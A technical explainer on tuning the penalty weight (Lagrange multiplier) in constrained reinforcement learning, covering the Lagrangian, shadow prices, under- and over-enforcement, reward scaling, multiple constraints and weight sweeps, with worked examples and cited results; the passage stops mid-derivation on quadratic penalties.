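# Tuning the Penalty Weight in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

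## What the penalty weight does

A penalty weight is a number that sets how heavily unwanted side effects count against reward in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and the policy's return is the average total reward it collects per episode.

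When the policy is a neural network, engineers usually improve it with a policy-gradient method. The method runs the current policy, uses the experience to estimate how a small change in each network parameter would affect the return, adjusts the parameters slightly to increase the return, and repeats. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in each update. It compares the probability of each action under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and once their ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further out brings no extra gain.

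Return rarely covers everything a designer cares about. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) give the example of wear and tear on a robot or its surroundings. They note that when the harmful actions can't be ruled out by hand, the agent has to learn to avoid them. A common approach is to measure the harm with a second signal, the cost, multiply it by a penalty weight, and subtract the result from the reward.

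### The constrained problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment of such problems, in which a single controller minimises one objective subject to inequality constraints on others. With one cost, and with return as the thing to maximise, the problem is

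$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the return. $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected cost, which adds up over an episode just as reward does. The cost limit $d$ is the largest expected cost the designer will allow. (Most papers also shrink later rewards and costs by a discount factor slightly below 1. That changes the numbers and leaves the structure alone.)

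*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) includes a small example of this kind. An agent on a grid has to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. It receives 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step outside it. The shortest route crosses the bridge that the researchers label unsafe, and the constraint requires the agent to stay off that bridge with 99% probability. If an episode with a crossing has a cost of 1 and any other episode a cost of 0, the constraint is a cost limit of 0.01.

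An agent trained only to maximize return will take the unsafe bridge. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) call such a policy tempting, meaning that it earns more return than the best policy within the limit. A tempting policy therefore always breaks the limit. Some tasks have no tempting policies. In those tasks, ordinary training for return also solves the constrained problem, so no penalty is needed.

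### The Lagrangian

Good algorithms exist for maximising a single quantity, so the usual approach is to fold the constraint into the objective. Beutler and Ross, in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, did this for processes whose reward and cost are averages over time. Their tool was a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device from constrained optimisation, and it carries over readily to returns and costs that add up over an episode. In place of the return, the agent maximises the Lagrangian:

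$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The bracket is positive when the policy's expected cost is above the limit, and it then equals the violation. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, which sets how much return one unit of violation cancels. At $\lambda = 0$ the cost has no influence, and as $\lambda$ grows, a policy needs more return to offset each unit of cost. The multiplier is never negative, since a negative one would reward the agent for incurring cost.

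For a fixed $\lambda$, the learning algorithm hardly changes. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. That leaves $J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$ to maximise. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) explains that this is ordinary reinforcement learning on the modified reward $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of a single step. Any standard algorithm can therefore be used. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) describe PPO as the most widely used one for this purpose.

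*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the PPO version. One network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. The algorithm uses these estimates to compute two advantages for each action: how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state, and how much more cost. The policy then trains on the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage.

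When $\lambda$ is fixed, the limit $d$ has no effect on the training signal. Two designers with different limits but the same weight therefore give their agents the same problem. The limit can affect training only through the choice of $\lambda$.

For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on the best return the constraint permits. This is because any policy within the limit has a violation term that is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. The candidate for the right multiplier is $\lambda^*$, the one that gives the lowest bound. Paternain and colleagues proved that the bound at $\lambda^*$ is exact, as long as rewards are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly under the limit. This was not obvious, because the problem is not convex, and in non-convex problems the lowest bound can be well above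 the true optimum.

Their proof covers policies of any form. They also show that for a neural network, which can only approximate some policies, the remaining gap is at most proportional to the approximation error. The theorem does not give the value of $\lambda^*$ in advance.

### Why the constraint is soft

Engineers call a constraint soft when a policy can break it but is penalized for doing so, and hard when the system makes breaking it impossible. A constraint enforced through a multiplier is soft.

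$J_C(\pi)$ is an average over episodes, so an agent in the two-bridge world can meet the limit while still taking the unsafe bridge in one episode out of a hundred. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes this objection for agents that must keep to a budget on each request, since a bound on expected cost does not directly express compliance on any particular request. Beutler and Ross describe a hard limit, but it applies to the time average. Xu and colleagues distinguish a limit on the cost of an episode from a stricter, state-wise limit, which requires the cost at every step to stay below the threshold. They note that the stricter form is harder to meet and that fewer researchers have worked on it.

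Proofs that Lagrangian methods satisfy the limit apply only to the final policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that the policies during training often violate it. Violations in a simulator do no physical damage, but on a physical robot they may result in a broken arm. Xu and colleagues define safe deployment as requiring the final policy to stay within the limit, and safe exploration as requiring every policy during training to do so as well.

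Finally, the Lagrangian penalizes violations but does not forbid them. Each unit of violation subtracts $\lambda$ from the objective, so a policy that gains more than $\lambda$ in return from that unit achieves a higher objective. Spoor and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as "not strict constraint enforcers by design".

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) applies both kinds of constraint to a mobile network in which base stations have energy budgets and users have a limited number of handovers between stations. During training, multipliers penalize the expected use of each budget. After training, a mask removes any action that would exceed the remaining budget, so a station with too little energy left has to stay off. The mask guarantees that every run stays within its budgets, which the multipliers cannot do. The researchers leave the mask off during training because an agent that never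 violates a budget gets no signal to learn from.

### The multiplier as a price

As a small example, suppose the policy is a single number $x$, with no episodes or randomness. The return is $-(x-3)^2$, the cost is $x$, and the cost limit is 1. Without the limit, the agent would choose $x = 3$, for a return of 0 and a cost of 3. The best choice within the limit is $x = 1$, with a return of −4.

With the penalty, the agent maximises

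$$-(x-3)^2 - \lambda (x - 1).$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(x-3) - \lambda$, to zero gives $x = 3 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 4$ this is $x = 1$, so a weight of 4 meets the limit exactly. Substituting $x = 3 - \lambda/2$ into the Lagrangian gives the upper bound from the previous argument, $\lambda^2/4 - 2\lambda$. This bound is lowest at $\lambda = 4$, where it equals −4, the best return within the limit.

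Each level of cost has a best achievable return, and the curve of best return against cost is the return-cost frontier. Training with a weight $\lambda$ aims to maximize return minus $\lambda$ times cost along this curve. Where the curve is steeper than $\lambda$, a little more cost adds more return than the penalty takes away, so the agent does better by moving up the curve. Where it is flatter, the agent does better by moving down. The agent settles where the slope equals $\lambda$, so to make it settle at the cost limit, the designer needs a weight equal to the frontier's slope there.

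In the example, cost equals $x$, so the frontier is the return function up to a cost of 3. Its slope is $6 - 2x$, which is 4 at $x = 1$.

Economists call this quantity a shadow price: the return gained from one more unit of allowed cost. In the example, raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lifts the best return from −4 to −3.61, a gain of 0.39, close to the 0.4 predicted from the shadow price. Raising the limit to 2 lifts the best return to −1, a gain of 3 compared with a predicted 4. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that a shadow price is reliable only for small changes. The same text explains why the multiplier is zero when the limit does not bind. With a limit above 3, the agent in the example would choose $x = 3$ anyway, so loosening the limit slightly would not improve its return.

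Rawat gives a fuller example, in which a factory decides each day how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy. Its total discounted emissions may not exceed 31.35 tons of carbon dioxide, which is 30% of what the most profitable unconstrained policy would emit. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, and the multiplier is 1.20, so one more ton of allowance is worth 1.20 in profit. A unit of production costs 2 with dirty energy and emits 3 tons, while with clean energy it costs 5 and emits half a ton. Switching one unit from dirty to clean therefore costs 3 more and saves 2.5 tons, which also gives 1.20 per ton. At that penalty the two energy sources are equally good, and in one state the best policy picks between them at random.

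When there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching a graph of facts, has separate budgets for the size of the subgraph it builds, for interaction steps and for tokens of text. The multiplier for each budget measures how much accuracy one more unit of that resource would add. Raising a multiplier penalizes use of the resource more heavily, and the trained policies use less of it.

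The right weight is the slope of a curve that the practitioner doesn't yet know. Tracing that curve means training policies at many levels of cost, which is most of the work that a well-chosen weight was supposed to save. Spoor and colleagues traced approximate frontiers for eight standard test tasks and found that the best weight depends strongly on the task, so a weight tuned for one problem may not suit another. The best weight also depends on the limit within a task. In one of their navigation tasks, return climbs steeply until cost reaches about 20 and only slightly after that, so a limit of 10 calls for a much larger weight than a limit of 100. In the running example, raising the limit from 1 to 2 would lower the right weight from 4 to 2. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning such weights "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself", because no straightforward relation links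 the weight to the cost of the resulting policy.

A designer who guesses the penalty weight can set it too low or too high. If the weight is below the return gained per unit of extra cost at the limit, the policy still benefits from exceeding the limit and settles at a cost above it, which is called under-enforcement. If the weight is above that rate, the policy settles at a cost below the limit and gives up return it could have earned within the constraint. This is called over-enforcement, and it produces an over-conservative policy.

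## Choosing the cost, the limit and the scale

### Preference or requirement

Under-enforcement and over-enforcement are errors only relative to a limit, and some costs have no natural limit. For example, a designer may want a robot to use less energy without having a specific figure in mind.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that engineers should write a non-negotiable requirement as a limit, and that a fixed-weight penalty is often the wrong default. They write about deep learning in general, where engineers add weighted penalties to a training loss much as they subtract weighted costs from a reward. Part of their argument is that a limit makes engineers more accountable. Suppose a classifier has to keep a fairness gap at zero, and the engineers train it with a weighted penalty on the gap. Anyone who lowers the weight to gain accuracy has relaxed the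 requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. If the team then reports only accuracy, nobody learns how large the gap became. With a stated limit, an engineer would have to raise the limit itself to relax the requirement, and colleagues could see and dispute that change.

This benefit comes more from writing down a limit than from the algorithm, since a team can train with a fixed weight and still test the result against a stated limit. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it in use. But a limit has the same units as the cost, so people who know nothing about the training can set it, and it carries over to a new network or task more easily than a weight does.

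Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty fits better when the quantity is a soft preference, one objective among several, or a proxy with no clear threshold. A limit would then separate acceptable from unacceptable more sharply than the problem warrants. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether lowering the cost below the threshold still helps. Spoor and colleagues repeat an observation from earlier benchmark work that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that once a system meets the threshold, lowering the cost further makes it no safer. If every further reduction still helps, the designer has a preference, and a penalty describes it well.

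### What the cost counts

A limit is easier to choose when the cost has a plain meaning. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) train video game characters using only indicator costs, which are 1 at a step where the agent shows some behaviour and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a rate between 0 and 1, so a designer can ask for an agent that stays off lava 99% of the time without knowing what total costs are typical for the task. They point out that with other kinds of cost, researchers have had to train an unconstrained agent first to find a sensible range for the limit.

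An indicator cost is also easy to reverse. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer swaps the 0s and 1s, and the result is still a cost. Flipping the sign of an ordinary cost would turn the penalty into a bonus, and an agent that collects a bonus at every step may delay finishing the episode.

Limits on total cost need more care, because the total may or may not include discounting. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks set the limit on the undiscounted sum over an episode, and that the limit must be on the same scale as the expected cost in the constraint. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, an episode of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the undiscounted cost can reach 1,000, but the discounted cost can reach only about 100. A limit of 25 therefore allows 25 unsafe steps if it applies to the undiscounted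 cost, but about 250 evenly spread unsafe steps if it applies to the discounted cost. Discounting also gives late events very little weight, since an unsafe step halfway through the episode adds less than 0.01 to the total.

Implementations often mix discounted and undiscounted costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports that the implementations it studies train their value functions on discounted targets but evaluate the policy on undiscounted totals. Stooke and colleagues adjust the multiplier using the undiscounted cost, which is possible because their episodes have a fixed maximum length. This keeps the limit easy to interpret, although the policy still learns from discounted estimates.

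Whichever total the designer picks, its average can meet the limit even when some episodes are very bad. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, a policy meets a limit of 25 with no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth. If that is unacceptable, the designer could change the cost, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to every episode whose total exceeds 25 and 0 to the rest, so that the limit caps the share of bad episodes.

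### Where the limit falls on the frontier

The same limit can take away most of the return in one task and almost none in another. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with a learned multiplier on two navigation tasks, Goal and Circle. When they raised the limit from 10 to 25, the average return in Goal rose from 6.6 to 22.8. In Circle it went from 42.4 to 41.8, a change much smaller than the spread between runs.

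The return-cost frontiers explain this. Circle's frontier flattens at a cost of about 20, but most of the rise in return comes earlier. Policies that Spoor and colleagues trained with one fixed weight already earned a return of 43 at a cost of about 4. In Button, another navigation task, the slope is roughly constant, so each extra unit of cost adds about the same return. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without breaking a speed limit, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

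Slopes are harder to compare across tasks. Spoor and colleagues describe the speed-limit tasks as more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their frontiers are steeper. They also attribute the difference to scale, since returns in the speed-limit tasks run into the thousands. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes a frontier ten times steeper without making the limit more restrictive. A fairer comparison uses the share of return lost to a tighter limit.

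Spoor and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing algorithms test each task at several limits, chosen from steeper and flatter parts of its frontier. They suggest 20 and 150 for Circle, 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. For the other three speed-limit tasks they suggest 5 and 400.

A designer whose limit comes from a real requirement can't move it to a more convenient part of the curve, but can still check whether it binds. One training run without a penalty gives a first indication. Stooke and colleagues included such runs to confirm that their limits were not trivial.

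### Leaving a margin

Training exactly to the limit leaves no room for error. In Goal, with a limit of 25, the ten runs with a learned multiplier averaged a cost of 25.5. In Circle the average was 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.7, so a run one standard deviation above the average would exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need to meet, but they do not test this.

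The return lost to such a margin depends on the frontier. In Goal, the return rose by about 1.1 per unit of allowed cost between limits of 10 and 25. If the curve is roughly straight there, training at 20 instead of 25 would lose about 5 of the 23 points of return. In Circle, the same margin would lose almost no return.

Designers can also build the margin into the cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for training teams of robots, requires a clearance of 0.05 metres in its three-dimensional tasks and defines the cost as any shortfall from that distance. A robot 0.02 metres from an obstacle therefore has a cost of 0.03, even though it has touched nothing. Unlike a count of collisions, this cost gives the agent a signal to learn from before its first collision.

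Before adding a margin to the limit, it helps to check whether the limit already contains one, because a second margin would give up return needlessly. Stooke and colleagues mention that real constraints may include a margin, and that designers can then accept some violation in exchange for return.

### The scale of reward and cost

The right weight depends on the units of reward. Suppose the designer of the running example multiplies every reward by 10. The return becomes $-10(x-3)^2$, and the agent settles where $-20(x-3) - \lambda = 0$, which gives $x = 3 - \lambda/20$. Meeting the limit of 1 now takes a weight of 40 instead of 4. The best policy has not changed, but a designer who kept the old weight would get $x = 2.8$, nearly three times the limit.

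A learned multiplier has the same problem. Stooke and colleagues point out that after such a change, the designer must also increase the multiplier's starting value and step size tenfold to keep the course of training the same. The balance between reward and cost can also shift considerably during a single run as the policy improves. They propose two remedies, one for the size of the policy update and one for the meaning of $\lambda$.

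The policy update follows the gradient of the Lagrangian, $\nabla J - \lambda \nabla J_C$, where $\nabla J$ and $\nabla J_C$ are the directions in parameter space that raise return and cost fastest. When $\lambda$ is large, this gradient is long, and the resulting jump in the parameters can destabilise learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by $1 + \lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\bigl(J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)\bigr).$$

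For a given $\lambda$, dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ does not change which policy is best, because the divisor is positive. The division gives return a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. These weights are 0.2 and 0.8 at $\lambda = 4$, and about 0.02 and 0.98 at $\lambda = 40$. Because they always add up to 1, the combined gradient can't be longer than the larger of the return and cost gradients, however high $\lambda$ climbs. The designer still has to find a suitable $\lambda$, because the division limits the step size without changing the balance between return and cost.

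To make $\lambda$ mean the same thing at any reward scale, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. The update becomes

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_C, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the return and cost terms of the update now have equal magnitude. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes both $\nabla J$ and $\beta$ ten times as large, so the direction of the update stays the same. In the running example, the gradients of return and cost at the limit are 4 and 1, so $\beta$ is 4 and the two terms cancel at $\lambda = 1$. With the larger rewards, $\beta$ is 40 and the terms still cancel at $\lambda = 1$.

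Stooke and colleagues tested the rescaling on PointGoal1, in which a simple robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. They set the cost limit to 25 and multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The settings of the multiplier's update, which included some damping, stayed the same. Without rescaling, the three runs differed widely. The multipliers differed by roughly a factor of ten from one run to the next, and the one for the largest rewards had not reached its full value when training ended. With rescaling, the cost and return curves were nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales.

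The results were similar with a four-legged robot on a harder task. On that task and on PointGoal1, Stooke and colleagues also tried a version of $\beta$ that compares how much the policy's behaviour would change if it trained on reward alone or on cost alone. This version also worked, but its curves were less uniform.

After rescaling, the two terms can cancel only at $\lambda = 1$ if the gradients are exact, because $\beta$ makes the gradients equally long before the shares apply. The rescaled $\lambda$ is therefore no longer the slope of the frontier or the shadow price. Spoor and colleagues used this rescaling in all their runs, so their weights, which range from 0.1 to 10, do not carry over to an implementation without it. Those weights still produced a range of trade-offs, presumably because real gradient estimates are noisy and training stops after a finite number of steps. Rescaling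 removes only the effect of arbitrary units, and the best weight in their runs still depended on the task.

### Several constraints

With several constraints, each weight has meaning only relative to the reward and the other weights. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the quantities may all have different units and that the designer has to choose the weights jointly.

Roy and colleagues measured how much harder it becomes to find good penalty weights as constraints are added. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker constraint alone, all seven runs met the requirement and many also did well on the main task. With the lava constraint added, 2 of the 49 combinations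 gave a good policy that met both requirements. With all three constraints, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid might have included one that did, but it would have required many more runs.

Expressing every limit as a rate puts the costs in common units, but reward may still be on a different scale. Many algorithms also normalise their training signal, and the result depends on whether they do this before or after applying the weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that makes several attempts at the same task and scores each attempt by its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the engineer normalises the weighted sum of reward and costs, every term is divided by the same standard deviation, which depends on all the weights. Raising the weight on one constraint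 then changes the influence of the others, and terms that vary a lot between attempts get more influence than their weights suggest. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the weights.

Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders in a small grid world with lava and a battery, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Combining first pushed both violation rates close to zero early in training and kept them there, although the learned multipliers were small. Standardising first let the rates rise towards the limit, so the agent used more of what the limit allowed. In a driving benchmark, the share of real scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area rose from 0.887 with combining first to 0.928 with standardising first, still short of the 0.99 target. As they acknowledge, separate standardisation also changes the objective, so the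 weights no longer apply to reward and cost in their original units.

One constraint can also dominate training. Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. The multiplier kept growing during the impossible phase, and the agent's performance collapsed. To prevent this, they normalise the weights on the main reward and the constraints so that they sum to 1. With a single constraint, this amounts to dividing by $1+\lambda$. The agent trained with normalised weights stayed stable.

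However, every constraint that gains weight takes some from the main reward. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints that the agent could satisfy one at a time, it learned to satisfy all five but failed to reach the goal. They then added a sixth constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and gave the main reward the larger of its own weight and that constraint's weight. With these changes, the agent learned to reach the goal while satisfying the other five constraints.

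## Setting a fixed weight, and what goes wrong when it is too low or too high

The most direct way to choose a fixed weight is to train policies at several weights and compare them. This is slow because each weight needs a full training run, but it requires no change to the learning algorithm and shows the designer how return and cost trade off.

### Sweeping the weight

The designer picks a range of weights and spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each weight is roughly the same multiple of the one before, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. This spacing makes sense because the designer often doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the right weight. Ten weights from 1 to 10 in steps of 1 would test nothing below 1, and would use two runs on 9 and 10, which probably give similar policies.

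The designer then trains a policy at each weight, keeps every other setting the same, and records return and cost separately. The penalised reward can't be used to compare these policies, because its definition changes with the weight. Averaging over the end of training reduces noise, and Spoor and colleagues use the last 5% of each run.

The next step is to plot return and cost against the weight. The right weight is where the cost curve crosses the limit. There should be only one crossing, because a heavier weight can't raise the cost of the best policy. To see this, suppose policy A is best at weight $\lambda_A$ and policy B is best at a heavier weight $\lambda_B$. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

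$$J(A) - \lambda_A J_C(A) \ge J(B) - \lambda_A J_C(B),$$
$$J(B) - \lambda_B J_C(B) \ge J(A) - \lambda_B J_C(A).$$

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves $(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\,(J_C(A) - J_C(B)) \ge 0$. Since $\lambda_B$ is larger than $\lambda_A$, the cost of B is no higher than the cost of A.

The designer can therefore refine the answer by bisection, training at the geometric mean of the two weights on either side of the crossing and keeping the half that contains it. In the running example, weights of 1, 3 and 10 give $x = 2.5$, $1.5$ and $-2$, so the crossing lies between 3 and 10. Their geometric mean, about 5.5, gives $x = 0.26$, which narrows the range to between 3 and 5.5. The next weight, 4.05, gives $x = 0.97$, just inside the limit of 1. If the two starting weights are a factor of ten apart, five bisections leave the two remaining weights within about 7% of each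 other.

Real training runs are noisier than this, and two runs with the same weight but different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) end at different costs. Bisection is especially vulnerable to this noise because one misleading run sends every later run into the wrong half of the range. The usual remedy is to train with several seeds at each weight and average their costs. If runs at a fixed weight vary as much as the learned-multiplier runs in Circle, which had a standard deviation of 7.7, an average over ten seeds still has a standard error of about 2.4. Once neighbouring weights differ in cost by less than that, the results of further bisection mostly reflect noise.

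Ramirez and colleagues work through an example of bisection from outside reinforcement learning. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most 50% of its connections to stay active, so they added a penalty proportional to the active share. They started with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1 and planned to stop when the active share was within one percentage point of the target.

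| Run | Penalty weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven runs of about eight minutes each, or about an hour in total, and ended half a percentage point over the 50% limit. A designer who had to stay under the limit would have to use the sixth run or keep searching. An error in the weight did little harm here, since training accuracy stayed between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs.

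### A sweep at full scale

Spoor and colleagues trained PPO at 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds per weight. They used four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs.

That makes 2,000 runs. Spoor and colleagues put the computing time at about 23 core-hours per run, where a core-hour is one hour of work by one processor core. The sweep took about 46,000 core-hours, or more than five years on a single core. One task needs 250 runs and 5,750 core-hours. A bisection over seven weights with ten seeds each would need 70 runs and about 1,600 core-hours, but it would find the weight for only one limit. A full sweep lets the designer read off the weight for any limit the cost curve crosses.

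The weights at which the cost curves crossed two different limits were as follows.

| Task | Weight for a limit of 25 | Weight for a second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
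| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

These figures indicate how precisely a designer has to set the weight. In Circle, increasing the weight by a third lowers the average cost from 25 to 10. Neighbouring weights in the sweep are about 21% apart, so even a grid of 25 weights has only one or two in that interval. In Push, the same reduction requires tripling the weight. In Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, slightly more than doubling the weight lowers the cost from 400 to 25.

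For a limit of 400, Hopper needs a weight of 0.07, which is below the lowest weight in the sweep. A range that includes the right weight for one limit can miss it for another, so the designer should check that the measured costs fall on both sides of the limit before refining the search.

Because Spoor and colleagues rescaled their gradients, 1 is a reasonable centre for a first sweep, and every weight for a limit of 25 is within a factor of five of it. Without rescaling, there is no such starting point. In an earlier version of the study, which covered only the navigation tasks and did not rescale, they chose a separate range for each task, ending at 2 for Circle and 8 for Button.

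The curves in that earlier version had a similar shape in all four tasks. Return kept falling as the weight rose past the crossing, so only weights near the crossing combined a high return with a cost within the limit. Because the curves are smoothed averages over seeds, an individual policy trained at the crossing can still exceed the limit and needs its own test.

The results of a sweep also depend on the algorithm. Spoor and colleagues ran a smaller sweep on Circle, with 15 weights and five seeds, using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. SAC produced a different curve of return against cost than PPO did, and PPO had the better trade-off. They call these results preliminary, but a designer who switches algorithms will probably need to repeat at least part of the sweep.

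### Too low and too high

In the running example, the right weight is 4, which gives the best policy within the limit, with a return of −4. A weight of 2 gives $x = 2$, so the cost is twice the limit, and the return is −1. A weight of 8 gives $x = -1$, which is two units below the limit, and the return is −16. Doubling the right weight therefore lowers the return by 12 units to reduce the cost further than the designer asked.

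A weight that is too low is easy to notice because the measured cost is above the limit. A weight that is too high is harder to notice because the policy meets the limit, and the lost return shows up only in a comparison with policies trained at lower weights. This is a good reason not to stop at the first weight that meets the limit.

Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) give a clear case of under-enforcement in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*. Their agent must set the power output of a simulated nuclear reactor to follow electricity demand while keeping one temperature above a minimum and another below a maximum. The reward is the negative squared gap between demand and output, and the cost at each step is 1 for each temperature limit broken. They trained the agent with PPO on a simplified model of the plant, because the full simulator takes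 days to produce one episode, and tested it on 30 new episodes.

The experiment compared five fixed weights with multipliers adjusted during training. The score in the table is the reward minus the number of violations, and the violation distance is how far, on average, the temperatures went past their limits.

| Weight | Score | Violation distance | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
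| 0.1 | −1600 | 0.67 | 37% |
| 0.2 | −746 | 0.26 | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | −262 | 0.00005 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | −258 | 0.00004 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | −273 | 0.0001 | 0.49% |
| Learned | −252 | 0.00003 | 0.15% |

Tripling the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the time in violation by a factor of almost 100. A designer who had tried only 0.1 and 0.2 might have concluded that penalties don't work on this problem. Raising the weight above 0.3 makes little further difference.

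At a weight of 0.5, all three measures are slightly worse than at 0.4. An exactly optimal policy can't violate the constraints more under a heavier weight, so either training went less well at 0.5 or the difference is chance. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it gives one figure per weight, with no spread across seeds. The score is also a poor guide to over-enforcement because it subtracts violations at the same rate whatever weight the agent trained with, and so doesn't isolate the tracking accuracy lost under a heavy weight.

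Sun and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that learning the multipliers is essential. The learned multipliers ended close to 0.4 and 0.5, and a fixed weight of 0.4 came within 3% of the learned version's score. The learned version spent less than half as much time in violation, but this may be partly because it had a separate multiplier for each temperature, whereas each fixed run is listed with a single weight. Its more certain advantage is that it didn't need a sweep to find a good weight.

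Ramirez and colleagues give a sharper example of over-enforcement, again from outside reinforcement learning. They trained a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. At a weight of 1, the average probability was 54% and accuracy was 99.5%. At the next weight, 2.15, the probability was 75% and accuracy fell to 74%. When they let training adjust the weight, it settled at 1.83, which met the target almost exactly with 84% accuracy. Overshooting the requirement by five points therefore reduced accuracy by ten points.

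The grid in that experiment had three weights per factor of ten, and the one useful region fell between two neighbouring weights, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a good weight there. The natural next step would have been to bisect that interval once or twice.

### Enforcement against stability

It is tempting to avoid the search by penalising the violation instead of the cost. The penalty is then zero within the limit, so a heavy one should do no harm to a policy that complies. A common choice is the squared violation, multiplied by a penalty factor $K$ and halved for convenience. In the running example, when $x$ is above the limit of 1, the agent maximises

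$$-(x-3)^2 - \frac{K}{2}(x-1)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-2(x-3) - K(x-1) = 0, \qquad x = \frac{6+K}{2+K}.$$

For $K = 2$, 18 and 198, the agent settles at $x = 2$, 1.2 and 1.02. A larger factor brings it closer to the limit but never all the way, because the penalty's pull, $K(x-1)$, which acts as the weight on cost, shrinks with the violation. Holding the agent at the limit would take a pull of 4, but the pull there is zero. *CSPO* (2026), which reviews penalty methods for constrained reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the constrained problem only as the factor goes to infinity.

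So why not use an enormous factor? The difficulty is that the agent has to find the optimum by taking steps. In gradient ascent, each update moves $x$ by a step size $\eta$ times the derivative. Near the point where the agent should settle, one update multiplies its distance from that point by

$$1 - \eta(2+K).$$

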